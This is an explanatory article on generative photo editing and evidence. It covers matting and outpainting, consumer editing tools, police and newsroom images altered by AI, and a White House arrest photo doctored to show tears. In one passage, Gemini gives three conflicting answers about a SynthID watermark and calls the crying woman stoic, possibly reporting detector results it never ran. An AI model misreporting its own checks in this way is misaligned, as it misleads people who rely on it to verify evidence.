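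| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair (F) | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Pale wall (B) | 220 | 220 | 210 |
| Recorded pixel (I), with α = 0.4 | 156 | 148 | 138 |
| Hedge in the new background | 40 | 110 | 50 |
| Correct pixel in front of the hedge | 48 | 82 | 42 |

The pixel's recorded red value is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 220 = 156. In front of the hedge it should be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. A hard outline can't produce that value because it treats the whole pixel as either hair or background. Treating it as hair keeps the red value at 156, which leaves a pale fleck against the green. Hundreds of these flecks form the light halo often visible around a badly cut-out head. If such pixels are treated as background instead, the loose strands disappear and the man's hair has an unnaturally smooth edge.

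The software has only the three recorded numbers in I, but it needs seven: three for the hair (F), three for the wall (B), and α. Many combinations fit. For example, the same pixel could come from an opaque strand of light grayish-brown hair, with α = 1. Traditional matting programs therefore start with a rough map that marks the certain subject, the certain background and an uncertain band between them. They estimate F and B from the nearest certain areas. If the estimated red values are 60 for F and 220 for B, then α = (156 − 220) / (60 − 220) = 0.4. Neural networks can learn to estimate α directly by training on pictures for which the correct α is known.

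The program also has to replace the recorded color with its estimate of the pure hair color. If it simply mixes 40% of the recorded pixel with 60% of the hedge, the red value is 86 instead of 48, because the recorded pixel still contains some of the pale wall's color. A well-made cutout therefore contains estimated colors around its edge, even if the interior is exactly as the camera recorded it.

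Matting leaves reflections and light from the old surroundings on the subject. If someone cuts out the hatchback and puts it on a driveway, its door may still reflect the shops across the street, and the light on it may come from the wrong side. For portraits, an earlier version of Google's *Edit your photos* describes Portrait light, a tool that adds light from a chosen direction and adjusts harsh shadows. Relighting software generally estimates which way each part of a face is turned, works out how much of the new light would reach it, and brightens or darkens it to match. Google also advertised Magic Editor presets that adjust the background and lighting with a single tap.

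A generative model can handle all these adjustments together. *Magic Fixup* (Alzayer, Xia and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Adobe and the University of Maryland, describes a tool that lets the user cut out parts of a photograph and move, resize, copy or delete them. The model then turns the rough edit into a realistic picture. It learned to do this from pairs of video frames up to ten seconds apart. Software shifted the contents of the first frame until they roughly lined up with the second, and the model was trained to turn this rough version into the real second frame. It could thus learn that a shadow moves with its car and a sleeve creases when an arm bends. An edit took less than five seconds, and people preferred the results to those of the best earlier methods 89% of the time.

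*Magic Fixup* uses a second network to carry over fine detail from the original photograph, but it still redraws the objects it moves. It does this on a 512-by-512-pixel image that has passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. If it moved the hatchback three meters down the street, it would redraw the dent too.

Google Photos also has a Move function, and the user can resize the selected object by pinching it. Even a small change in size could mislead an examiner who measures people's height from photographs. If someone shrinks a man by a tenth, he would measure 162 centimeters instead of 180.

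### A drawn mask or a spoken request

With Generative Fill in Photoshop, the user selects an area and can type a short description of what should go there. Adobe promises suitable shadows, reflections, lighting and perspective. Photoshop puts the generated content on a new layer above the photograph and keeps the original pixels underneath. Anyone who has the Photoshop file can hide that layer to see what the camera recorded, and can also see roughly where the editor worked. This information is lost when the editor exports an ordinary JPEG, which merges the layers into one picture.

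Google Photos takes a different approach, letting users describe the edit they want. Google introduced the feature in August 2025, starting with the Pixel 10 phone in the United States, and added support for Content Credentials at the same time. The user taps "Help me edit" and types or speaks a request. Google's Gemini model interprets the request and picks the tools, and the user can then ask for further changes. The launch examples included removing cars from the background and, in a single request, removing reflections and fixing faded colors.

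Google (2025) opened the feature to all eligible Android users in the US in September and began adding it to the iPhone version of the app in November. In January, Google (2026) launched it in India in seven languages. It works there on any Android phone with at least 4 gigabytes of memory and Android 8.0, so people don't need a new or expensive phone to use it.

In Photoshop, the edit stays inside the selection, so the person who drew it knows which part of the picture could have changed. After a spoken request, the user has to compare the result with the original to find out what changed. Google Photos makes this easy by showing the original when the user holds a finger on the preview. But someone who asked to remove the cars will probably look at where the cars were, and may miss a change to a sign elsewhere in the picture.

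Users can also leave the choice of edit to the software. Google suggests the request "make it better" for those who don't know where to start. That might mean warmer colors in a birthday party photo, but if a tenant photographs a wall to document a stain, the model could treat the stain as a flaw and remove it.

The largest change so far concerns faces. Marzan (2025), in *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos*, announced that users could ask the app to remove a friend's sunglasses, open someone's eyes or make a person smile. The app bases the edit on other pictures of the same person in the user's private library, so the eyes should look right even to people who know the person well. If the photograph is supposed to show whether a security guard was asleep, the same edit would make a sleeping guard look awake.

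### What the tools refuse and what they keep

Google once had stricter rules for faces. In 2023, Android Authority found error messages in the code of Google Photos for edits that Magic Editor would refuse. The refused edits included changes to faces, parts of people's bodies, large selections, and documents such as ID cards and receipts. Testers could still edit invoices, according to TechRadar's *Google Photos' Magic Editor will refuse to make these edits*. Two years later Google was advertising changes to faces as a reason to use the app, so an old list of refusals is a poor guide to what someone could have done to a recent photograph.

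Apple presents itself as more cautious. *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers* quotes Jon McCormack, who leads the company's iPhone camera work, saying that Apple isn't "doing AI for the sake of AI". The article contrasts this with Google and Samsung phones, which let users erase people, move them around and add new objects. Apple's Spatial Reframing generates new content only where the shift in viewpoint leaves gaps, and AI Directory reports that Extend can add no more than 25% at the edges. At that limit, generated content makes up 20% of the extended picture if the 25% applies only to the width, or 36% if it applies to both width and height.

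These limits mostly affect what a user can add. Apple has made removal easier. PetaPixel's *Apple’s Photos App is Getting Three New AI-Powered Editing Tools* (2026) describes an Apple demonstration in which Clean Up removed several people from one photograph. The tool now has a fast setting for simple edits and a high-quality one for detailed scenes, according to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*. Removing a person from a photograph that shows who was at a meeting is as serious as adding one.

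| | Photoshop Generative Fill | Google Photos | Apple Photos in iOS 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the user chooses the change | Selects an area and can add a prompt | Taps, circles or brushes an object, or makes a request | Picks or circles an object, widens the frame, or drags to shift the viewpoint |
| Where the original remains | On the layer below, until export | Behind a Revert button, or as a separate photo if the user saved a copy | In the photo library, where the user can revert the edit |
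| Published limits | None on Adobe's page for the feature | Editing by request only for adults with personal accounts | Daily limits on some features |

Adobe's page and the launch posts from Google and Apple include no figures on how often people use these tools.

All three programs can keep the original, but usually only the person who made the edit has it, and someone who receives the picture in a message normally gets just the edited version. Apple's tools also work on pictures the user didn't take, including images from the web and from other cameras, according to Beebom's *How to Use Extend Tool in iOS 27 Photos App on iPhone*. Reverting one of those only restores the file the user received. Apple says it doesn't store personal data for edits that run on its servers, so an investigator would have to look for the original on the phone or in the user's iCloud library. MacRumors' *iPhone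 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that owners of the newest iPhones can also turn on a mode that keeps a signed reference image next to each photo for comparison.

Google Photos lets users change a photo's date and time, and the app then displays the new ones. A shared or downloaded copy may still carry the date that the camera saved. A screenshot of the app is therefore weaker evidence than the file in a dispute about whether a dent was there before a rental began.

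### What people use them for

Most of these edits will never matter to a court or an insurer. People restore faded pictures of their grandparents, remove strangers from holiday photos and straighten horizons, and sellers put their goods on a plain background. Speaking a request can also help someone who has trouble tracing an outline on a small screen. Some edits protect privacy. Google is now giving users worldwide a Redact tool that blurs sensitive information (Gangwar, 2026, *These Google Photos features are now available to even more users*). Someone sending an insurer a photograph of a damaged desk can use it to hide a bank statement lying there.

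A redaction like that is visible, so the insurer can ask what is under it. If the owner instead erases the bank statement with a generative tool, the insurer sees an empty stretch of desk and has no reason to ask. The owner's motive may be innocent in both cases, but the second picture contains an invented piece of the desk that the claim is about.

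## Police evidence photos and a news photo that changed more than was asked

Police officers and journalists have damaged photographs while trying to make minor edits, such as adding a logo or fitting a portrait to a screen. The main evidence of their intent is their own accounts, which they usually gave after people complained. The changes are easier to establish, because in most cases someone later published the original.

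### A police patch in Westbrook, Maine

In June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, arrested six people in a drug raid and seized about 61 grams of fentanyl and 23 grams of methamphetamine, according to Latin Times' *Maine Police Insist AI Photo of Drugs Seized in Bust* (2025). An officer photographed the bags of white powder on a countertop with a scale and a spoon. The department usually places a real badge next to the items in such photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025). This time the officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's patch to the photograph, then sent the result to a colleague, who posted it on Facebook on June 29.

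Hundreds of people criticized the picture. The Sun Journal reported complaints about malformed lettering and muddled lines, and PetaPixel mentioned an unnatural sheen. On Tuesday morning the department defended the picture, writing that the packaging was probably foreign and that whoever made it might have used AI to design a fake label. It added that it "would never generate an AI photo to try and depict evidence".

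The explanation was a guess, though not an absurd one, since some drug packaging does carry nonsense text. The department had both the original photograph and the drugs to check it against. The error became clear when the officer showed the original to Captain Steven Goldberg and the two of them noticed the differences. The television station KTVZ reported that the department admitted the alteration and published the original at 12:50 that afternoon.

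The words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" (a brand of medicine for opioid addiction) were legible in the original but gibberish in the edited version. Some packages had also shrunk and other items had disappeared, as the Bangor Daily News (2025) reported.

The department's apology blamed a "photoshop app". The police named ChatGPT only later, according to the Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust*. The choice of tool affects what else in the photo might have changed. Photoshop can add a logo on a separate layer and leave the photograph unchanged, but according to PetaPixel, ChatGPT edited the entire image.

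The shrunken and missing packages suggest a fully regenerated edit, in which the model redrew the scene using the photograph as a guide. The autoencoder alone could have garbled the small lettering, but it leaves objects in place and at roughly the same size. This inference is based on the two pictures, not on an examination of the software.

Westbrook's correction was unusually thorough. The police published the original photo and invited journalists to see the evidence, according to *Westbrook Police Respond to Allegations of AI-Generated Photo* (Tomic, 2025). A newspaper photographer took a new picture of the drugs the same day, which was possible because the police still had the packages. A bruise that has since healed, or damage to a car that a garage has since repaired, can't be photographed again.

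Goldberg said the department would no longer use AI for social media posts. Two days later the police chief, Sean Lally, told the Bangor Daily News that it would stop posting pictures of evidence altogether. The department was also updating its social media policy, which dated from before AI tools were common. Lally planned no specific training on AI. That looks like a gap, because Goldberg had said that nobody in the department knew ChatGPT could change a picture in this way. An officer who wanted to tidy up a photograph for a case file would not learn of that risk from a rule about Facebook posts. The sheriff in Penobscot County, in the Bangor area, described a broader rule under which deputies may use AI to check spelling or grammar, but not to analyze evidence or handle photographs.

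### The wrong number on the money in Vancouver

A year later, police in Vancouver, Canada, had similar trouble with a picture of seized cash and drugs. *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash* (Steacy, 2026) reported that the picture, posted on June 24, carried a "made with AI" label and drew a backlash. It accompanied a statement about nine arrests around a busy transit station, in which officers seized 114 grams of drugs, $3,000, a samurai sword and several knives.

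Sergeant Adam Donalson told CTV News, which published Steacy's report, that police had used software to remove the names of the accused from the photograph. That is a good reason to edit a photograph, but the published picture also appeared to show $50 bills with the number "20" on them. Canadian $50 bills are red and $20 bills are green, which would have helped local viewers notice the mismatch.

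The "made with AI" label appeared on X but not on Facebook, where the department still received heavy criticism. One commenter asked, "are we faking evidence now?" People could spot errors this crude without the label. The label showed that AI had played some part, but not that the police had wanted to remove names or that the money had changed.

Donalson did not name the software, so any account of what it did is a guess. If it had spliced the edited names into the original photo, bills elsewhere on the table would have kept their numbers, so it most likely regenerated the whole image. A loosely drawn mask could also explain the change if the names were on a piece of paper that touched the cash. The mistake itself doesn't show which happened. A 2 is close to a mirror image of a 5, so a model could have confused them when it lost fine detail, or it could have drawn a banknote with a common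 number.

Either way, the error changes the amount of money shown, since ten $50 bills are worth $500 and ten $20 bills are worth $200. Saleem (2026) reports in *Vancouver Police Just Swapped Their AI-Edited Drug Bust Photos For New Ones* that the photograph also included handwritten notes of cash totals and drug weights. A defense lawyer who counted the bills in such a picture and compared the result with the written total would find money missing and might reasonably ask who took it.

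The police deleted the picture and posted the original, cropped to remove the names. Cropping did what the first edit was meant to do without generating any new content, but it did not end the doubts. Saleem quotes an X user who asked whether the police were now claiming that this was the "real" photo. Outsiders had no uncropped original to compare it with, and by then they had a reason not to take the department's word. CTV News asked whether the department had a policy on using AI in its public communications and got no answer.

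### A clearer picture of the wrong guitar in Auckland

In a New Zealand case from September 2026, the request was to sharpen a blurry picture, which sounds even safer. The fullest account, News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), is an AI-written article based on reporting by the public broadcaster RNZ, so its details deserve some caution. The Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* reported the same story, so the basic event is not in doubt.

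Auckland police recovered a stolen bass guitar more than three years after the theft and posted a photograph of it on Facebook, describing it as a Fender worth NZ$4,299. The headstock in the photograph carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and one commenter valued the instrument at $600. The manager of the music store that owned it told RNZ that it was a Fender. The police said that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus", and they deleted the post.

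An ordinary sharpening filter increases the contrast along edges already in the picture, so lettering that is too blurred to read stays unreadable. A generative tool can instead draw a logo that would look right on such a guitar, and Squier basses look a lot like Fender ones. The police have not said which tool the staff member used or how much of the picture it changed, but it redrew at least the headstock.

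This error is more worrying than Westbrook's gibberish because the false logo was crisp and showed a real brand name. Viewers noticed it because it contradicted the caption. If the police had asked whether anyone recognized the bass without naming the make, its owner might have scrolled past the picture. In this case the identification didn't depend on the photograph, because officers had traced the bass through an online listing with a matching serial number.

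New Zealand Police publish a policy on the acceptable use of generative AI. According to slides by Chen, it was approved on March 10, 2025, eighteen months before the guitar post. News Wire reports that the policy requires staff to label AI output and name the tool unless there is a clear operational reason not to. The police said that the edit went against their processes. Even if the staff member had followed the labeling rule, readers would have learned only that AI had been used on the picture, and they would still have seen a Squier.

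### A dress that became a crop top

The police cases all involve changes inside the frame, but in January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News Melbourne published a photograph with false detail that was probably added outside the original frame. For a story on duck hunting, it had used an online photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian state parliament for the Animal Justice Party. In the broadcast version, her white sleeveless dress had become a halter top and a skirt with a bare midriff between them, according to CBS News' *Australian TV news channel sparks outrage for editing photo of lawmaker*. Her breasts also looked larger.

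Purcell noticed the changes and posted the two versions side by side. The original, published in a local newspaper, the Bendigo Advertiser, shows her in a dress that covers her stomach, according to The New Daily's *Nine apologises after MP photoshopped with ‘enlarged boobs’* (2024). She later pointed out that her whole stomach is tattooed and that the tattoos are missing from the altered picture, as Newsio (2024) reported. The software had no record of the tattoos, so it drew plain skin.

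Hugh Nailon, the director of Nine News Melbourne, apologized without reservation. He said the graphics department had resized the picture to fit the program's format, and that "automation by Photoshop" had produced the differences. Adobe replied that any such changes "would have required human intervention and approval". Many news outlets treated this as a rebuttal.

The two statements are compatible, as Crikey argued. Somebody at Nine had to start the tool, accept a result and send it to air, so Nine is responsible for the broadcast. But Photoshop can extend a picture without a written prompt, so that person may not have asked for a bare midriff. Adobe's reply addresses who approved the picture but doesn't explain where the crop top came from.

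Cam Wilson, the Crikey journalist who made this argument, then tried to reproduce the result. He took photographs of six politicians, three men and three women, cropped them just below the chest and had Photoshop generate the lower half of each body. He left the prompt blank and looked only at the first three versions it offered. Photoshop always put the men in suits or full-length trousers. Purcell appeared in what looked like bikini briefs or tiny shorts. Pauline Hanson, a party leader, appeared in a short dress in one picture and in sports tights with a bare midriff in another. Jacinta Allan, the state premier, appeared in briefs. When Wilson used a different photograph of her, Photoshop generated trousers, the only time it did so for a woman.

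Wilson called the test far from scientific. He made few attempts, and the men's and women's clothes differed to begin with. It still shows that Photoshop could, at the time, produce a picture much like Nine's without anyone asking for it. A reader who uses Photoshop suggested in the comments that this happens because Adobe trains its model on stock photographs, which lean toward what sells in advertising. That is plausible, but Wilson's test can't confirm it.

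The crop affects the result as much as the training data does. Thomson (2024), in *Nine was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress*, explains that if the photograph reaches Purcell's hips, Photoshop continues the dress. If it stops at mid-torso, the model has to generate the rest of her outfit, and a white top fits the visible part as well as a white dress does. Crikey used a cropped picture that appeared to be the one Nine had started from. Someone replying to a reader under TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* (2024) concluded from the source picture that AI had filled in the midriff and more.

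Outpainting explains the midriff better than the larger breasts. It should not change a chest that is already in the picture, except in a narrow strip along the join, but the crop may have cut through Purcell's chest. CBS News points to another possibility, a translucent gray square in the graphic that seems to accentuate her chest. Nine never specified the Photoshop feature, so outpainting is an inference, although a strong one. Purcell accepted the apology but told an interviewer, "I'm not sure I buy the AI excuse", according to Ward, Offer and Brown in *Channel Nine's 'sexist' AI image of MP Georgie Purcell*.

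### The same mistake in a conference advertisement

In October 2024, the product designer Elizabeth Laraki found an advertisement for an AI conference where she was due to speak. In the ad, her blouse was unbuttoned further than in the photograph she had supplied, and something like a bra showed underneath. The blouse's pockets were also gone, according to NDTV's *Unbuttoned Blouse, Made-Up Bra* (2024).

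Laraki contacted the organizer, who apologized and found out what had happened. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, gives her account of the steps:

1. Laraki sent the organizers a vertical portrait.
2. A designer cropped it to a square for the conference website.
3. The person handling social media did not have the original and copied the square version from the site.
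4. To fit the advertisement, a designer made the square taller with an AI tool, which invented the lower part.

The portrait could have become more revealing without anyone in this chain intending it. The organizers already had the real lower part of the portrait in a file Laraki had sent them. Nine could have found more of Purcell's photograph in the Bendigo Advertiser. In both cases, software generated a substitute for something a camera had recorded, and one request for the full picture would have made that unnecessary. The surviving originals also made it possible to prove the generated parts wrong. There is usually no original to check against when outpainting extends a photograph beyond what the camera captured.

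### What newsrooms allow

Australian journalists already had a rule against pictures like Nine's. The code of ethics of their union, the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, requires accurate pictures and disclosure of "any manipulation likely to mislead". Thomson, who studies visual journalism at RMIT University in Melbourne, said careless use of AI breaks the code. The code doesn't prohibit particular tools, so it only helps if someone notices that a picture is misleading. Nailon announced no new rule in the apology quoted by CBS News.

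Some newsrooms are stricter. Thomson spent a year interviewing photo editors and people in related jobs, and found that some outlets bar staff from generating any content with AI. Others allow it only for illustrations that nobody could mistake for a photograph, such as a bitcoin symbol for a finance story. Either rule would have kept the picture of Purcell in a crop top off the air, as long as the graphics department understood that resizing a picture with Photoshop could count as generating content.

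News agencies can also withdraw a picture after publication. In March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her children, and the major agencies quickly pulled it and sent "kill notices", as Fortune (2024) reported. That case did not involve a generative tool. The agencies' response shows that newsrooms can reject an edited photograph without first establishing that anyone meant to deceive.

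### Does a harmless purpose make an edit harmless?

The police edits arguably did little damage. The pictures were Facebook posts, not court exhibits. The drugs, the cash and the guitar all existed, and nobody has reported a prosecution that relied on the altered pictures. The errors also look accidental, because they understated what the police had found. They made Westbrook's seizure look smaller, Vancouver's cash look less valuable and Auckland's guitar look like a cheaper one.

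This supports the officers' accounts of what they intended, but it doesn't make the pictures more accurate. A photograph of seized drugs records the number and size of the packages and the writing on them, and the Westbrook edit changed all of these. In Vancouver the error was in the denomination of the money, and in Auckland it was in the make of a stolen object. Even if a user asks only for a logo, software that regenerates the whole image can change anything in it.

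An officer who has asked for a patch will mostly look at the patch. Members of the public noticed more, but the complaints newspapers reported from Westbrook were about lettering, lines and texture. The police discovered that items were missing when they compared the post with the original. If the model had spelled "Suboxone" correctly, the picture might still be on Facebook without those items. Newer models are better at lettering, so viewers can't rely on misspellings to reveal an edit. The known cases are probably a poor guide to how often this happens, because each became news after someone spotted a mistake.

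Public trust suffered even though the evidence was intact. Karyn Sporer, a sociologist at the University of Maine, told the Bangor Daily News that Westbrook's post could add to existing skepticism about the police. Purcell, who was hurt more directly, told the BBC that people were using the picture to abuse her online, and an apology for a technical error did not undo that.

Most of these edits didn't need a generative tool. The Westbrook officer could have put a badge on the counter before taking the picture, and the Vancouver police could have cropped out the names or covered them with black bars. Nine could have filled the spare space on the screen with a plain background. No edit can recover the guitar lettering that the camera didn't capture, but the police had the guitar and could have taken another photograph.

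## The White House photograph of an arrested protester

On January 22, 2026, the White House posted a photograph on X that shows Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney from Minnesota, weeping as an agent leads her away in handcuffs. Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, had posted the same photograph about half an hour earlier, and in her version Levy Armstrong is calm. Nobody has claimed that this edit was meant to be harmless, as the police in Westbrook, Vancouver and Auckland all said of theirs.

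### Two versions in one morning

The arrest followed a protest the previous Sunday inside Cities Church in St. Paul, where a local Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official is a pastor. Levy Armstrong and two others face charges under a 1994 law on access to clinics and places of worship, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*. Noem posted her photograph on Thursday morning. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) describes Levy Armstrong as looking detached and defiant in it.

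In the White House version her mouth is open and tears run down her face. Text on the picture calls her a "far-left agitator" and accuses her of "orchestrating church riots". The post did not disclose the edit, and the picture had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* called the picture highly realistic and found no watermark or other visible sign of alteration. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, reposted it, according to the news site Blavity.

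Her skin is also darker. Levy Armstrong objected to this as much as to the tears. She compared the picture to racist propaganda of the Jim Crow era and called it "degrading" to reduce her to a scared, crying woman, according to International Business Times UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*. The tears were almost certainly deliberate, but the darker skin could equally be a requested change or a side effect, since a model that redraws a face can shift its color unasked. The picture alone isn't enough to tell which, and the White House has not explained how the picture was made.

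Somebody had also edited Noem's version, blurring the agent's face. The blur is obvious and has no bearing on whether Levy Armstrong was crying.

### Laying one file over the other

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded the forensics company GetReal Security, overlaid the two pictures and concluded that the White House had shared a manipulated one. Comparing a suspect file with an original is among the simplest forensic methods:

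1. The examiner scales and shifts one file until fixed points, such as a shirt button or the edge of a door, fall in the same place in both.
2. Software subtracts the brightness of each pixel in one file from the brightness of the matching pixel in the other.
3. The examiner looks for areas where the difference is larger than ordinary compression would cause.

Social media sites compress uploaded pictures, so two copies of one photograph rarely match exactly. The differences caused by compression are usually faint and scattered along edges, whereas a redrawn mouth shows up as a solid patch.

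Levy Armstrong's body, the agent and the background are the same in both versions, as the technology site Futurism pointed out. Two photographs taken half a second apart would differ in details such as the folds of a coat or the position of a foot. Both versions must therefore come from a single exposure, in which she can have had only one expression.

An overlay can't tell which of the two expressions is the real one, since the difference would look the same if Noem had posted the forgery. Other evidence answers that:

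- Image search tools found the calm version first in Noem's posts and the weeping one first on the White House account, according to The Intercept.
- Her attorney, Jordan Kushner, was at the arrest and said she "definitely wasn't crying".
- Other photographs and video show a mostly impassive expression, as an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.
- The New York Times ran both files through an AI detector, Resemble.AI, which rated Noem's as real and found signs of manipulation in the other, according to the digital rights group EFF.

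A close comparison of the backgrounds might also show whether the edit was spliced into the original or the whole image was regenerated, though compression hides some of the evidence. The Daily Herald reported Farid's conclusion but did not address this question. The newspaper also said it was unclear whether the editor had used AI or older tools.

### If Noem had not posted her version

Without Noem's post, the public would have had no original to compare with the forgery. The video would still have been strong evidence, but a person can break down and recover within seconds, so anyone defending the picture could have said that the photographer caught the one moment when the protester wept. The witnesses quoted in the press were her attorney and her husband, and a hostile reader could have dismissed both as biased. Detection software would have helped a little, but it misses some edits and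 flags some genuine photographs.

Her lawyers could have asked a court to order the government to hand over the camera file. That might have settled the matter, but only long after the picture had drawn millions of views. An edited photograph can also distort people's memory of an event, so a late correction may not undo the effect.

In Westbrook, the police published the original to correct their mistake. In this case, an administration official had published the original before the forgery was public, apparently without knowing what the White House would do with it. Someone planning a forgery more carefully would keep the original private.

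### "The memes will continue"

Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director at the White House, responded on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Abigail Jackson, a White House spokeswoman, mocked people for asking whether the picture was digitally altered. When The Intercept asked about the picture, the White House referred the publication to Dorr's post.

This answer to the charge of forgery concedes the point, since nobody would call an unaltered arrest photograph a meme. But the concession came in separate posts, so people who saw only the picture didn't learn of it. David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the word seemed meant to present the picture as a joke and so shield it from criticism. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes a defender, the Republican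 consultant Zach Henry, who said that people who spend a lot of time online would recognize a meme at once, while grandparents might not and would ask their families about it "because it looks real".

Henry's defense accepts that some viewers will take the tears for real, which is hard to reconcile with calling the picture a joke. The administration had posted many other images that were obviously not news. Farid cited a video in which Trump drops feces on protesters from a fighter jet, which he called tasteless but not designed to deceive. He put the arrest picture "on the deceptive side" because it was realistic and unlabeled. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought its subtlety made it worse than an obvious fake.

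Farid also worried that people would doubt genuine evidence. The government had been publishing images of what it said were Venezuelan drug boats, and he asked why anyone should believe those now. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, complained to Huamani that people should be able to rely on the government for accurate information.

Two defense lawyers disagreed about the picture's effect on Levy Armstrong's case. Jeffrey Lichtman said some people might read her apparent fear as guilt, and that he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby expected that a judge would neither dismiss the case nor impose a meaningful penalty for it, and he thought the federal charges were the real outrage. The damage they had in mind would come from potential jurors seeing the picture online, and neither suggested that prosecutors would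 offer it as proof.

### How an invisible watermark works

The Intercept also tried to identify the tool that made the edit by checking the photograph for SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures from its consumer AI products.

A much simpler watermark shows how a mark can be invisible and still readable. Take a photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 255. A program has a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random, and it adds that pattern to the photograph. Every pixel becomes one step brighter or darker, which nobody will notice. To find the mark, a detector with the same pattern computes:

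score = average of (pixel − mean brightness) × pattern

In an unmarked photograph, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, and the score is close to 0. In a marked one, each pixel contributes an extra 1, because (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) both equal 1. The score is then close to 1. If brightness typically varies by 50 around its mean, the random error in the score is about 50 divided by the square root of the number of pixels:

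| Area tested | Pixels | Score if marked | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.05 |
| A quarter of it, after cropping | 262,144 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A face of 100 by 100 pixels | 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 |

A detector that reports a mark whenever the score is above 0.5 will almost never be wrong about the whole photograph or the quarter, provided it can line the pattern up with the cropped picture. With the face alone, it would wrongly flag about one unmarked patch in six. This matters for small edits, because if someone generates a weeping face with a tool that adds a watermark, then pastes only the face into the original photograph, most of the mark is lost.

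SynthID uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023 and described two networks trained together, one to add a mark that suits the picture and one to detect it. Developers of such systems usually crop, shrink and compress marked pictures during training so that the networks learn to make marks that survive these changes. Google says SynthID's marks can survive cropping and compression, which would let a detector find them after someone posts a picture on social media.

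A positive result from such a detector is evidence that a tool using the watermark produced or processed the picture, but it doesn't show what the tool changed. Apple's Photos app is now adopting SynthID too, so a mark in a newer photograph may not come from a Google app.

### Three answers from Gemini

Google tells people who want to check a picture to ask its chatbot, Gemini. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes three attempts to do this on the same day.

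For the first, the reporters uploaded three images: the White House picture as saved from X, a copy of it that they had cropped and re-encoded, and Noem's version. Gemini replied that, according to SynthID, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept then reported that the White House had altered the photograph with Google's AI.

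A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked whether the reporters could. When the reporters tried again, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although they had asked for it by name. It called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, but the picture they had asked about shows her crying.

The reporters tried again less than an hour later. This time, Gemini's answer was that a SynthID analysis showed the picture "was not made with Google AI", but that other companies' tools couldn't be ruled out. Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first prompt, which the reporters had not saved, and never explained the discrepancy. On January 24, The Intercept revised its original story and headline.

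The reporters saw two possible explanations. Either SynthID had at first detected a watermark that wasn't there, or it had later missed one that was. A third explanation is that Gemini, which is a language model, may have reported a SynthID result without running the detector, or misreported the detector's output. Gemini's second answer makes this a serious possibility, because it got even the woman's expression wrong. That answer also contained no SynthID result, so there were at most two detector readings to compare.

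Gemini didn't flag Noem's photograph, but this is a weak control because the reporters submitted it together with the other two, and the chatbot could have told the versions apart from the faces alone. A better test would run the detector directly on each file many times, along with pictures known to have the mark and pictures known to lack it. The reporters couldn't easily do that, since the public had no simple way to check for SynthID except through Google's own tool. They gave Google the files and information about the prompt so the company could search its logs.

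SynthID had a clearer success earlier that month, when it helped to expose a supposed arrest photograph of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, as AI-generated. In Levy Armstrong's case, the proof of manipulation never depended on SynthID, and the only open question is whether Google's software was involved. Gemini's second answer would do more harm in a case without a published original. Someone who had only the weeping version and asked Gemini about it might have concluded that it was genuine.

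### Which assistants would make the edit

The New York Times made nearly identical pictures by asking Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter Noem's photograph, EFF reported. Gizmodo also tried several assistants and found that Gemini and ChatGPT would alter the photograph to show Levy Armstrong crying, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused, according to a summary in Particle.news' *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears*. Claude's refusal may not reflect its rules, because it had no built-in photographic image generator at the time.

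These trials show that the edit takes little skill. The edit is also harder to trace if two companies' tools produce almost the same picture, because no one can tell from the picture alone which tool the White House used, if it used either.

A good rule for refusing such requests is hard to write because changing someone's expression is an ordinary edit that Google Photos advertises. An assistant could notice the handcuffs and refuse to alter the face of a person under arrest, but it usually can't know who will publish the result or whether they will label it. Refusals also do little to stop a determined person while other assistants comply, since anyone Copilot turns down can try Gemini.

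### The airport photograph with Xi Jinping

Eight months later, Trump himself posted an altered picture of a real event. On September 23, 2026, he welcomed Xi Jinping at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland, and cameras recorded him grimacing as a B-1 bomber flew overhead. In the picture he posted on Truth Social the next day, he salutes with a stern face. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* reported that the picture appeared to be altered with AI.

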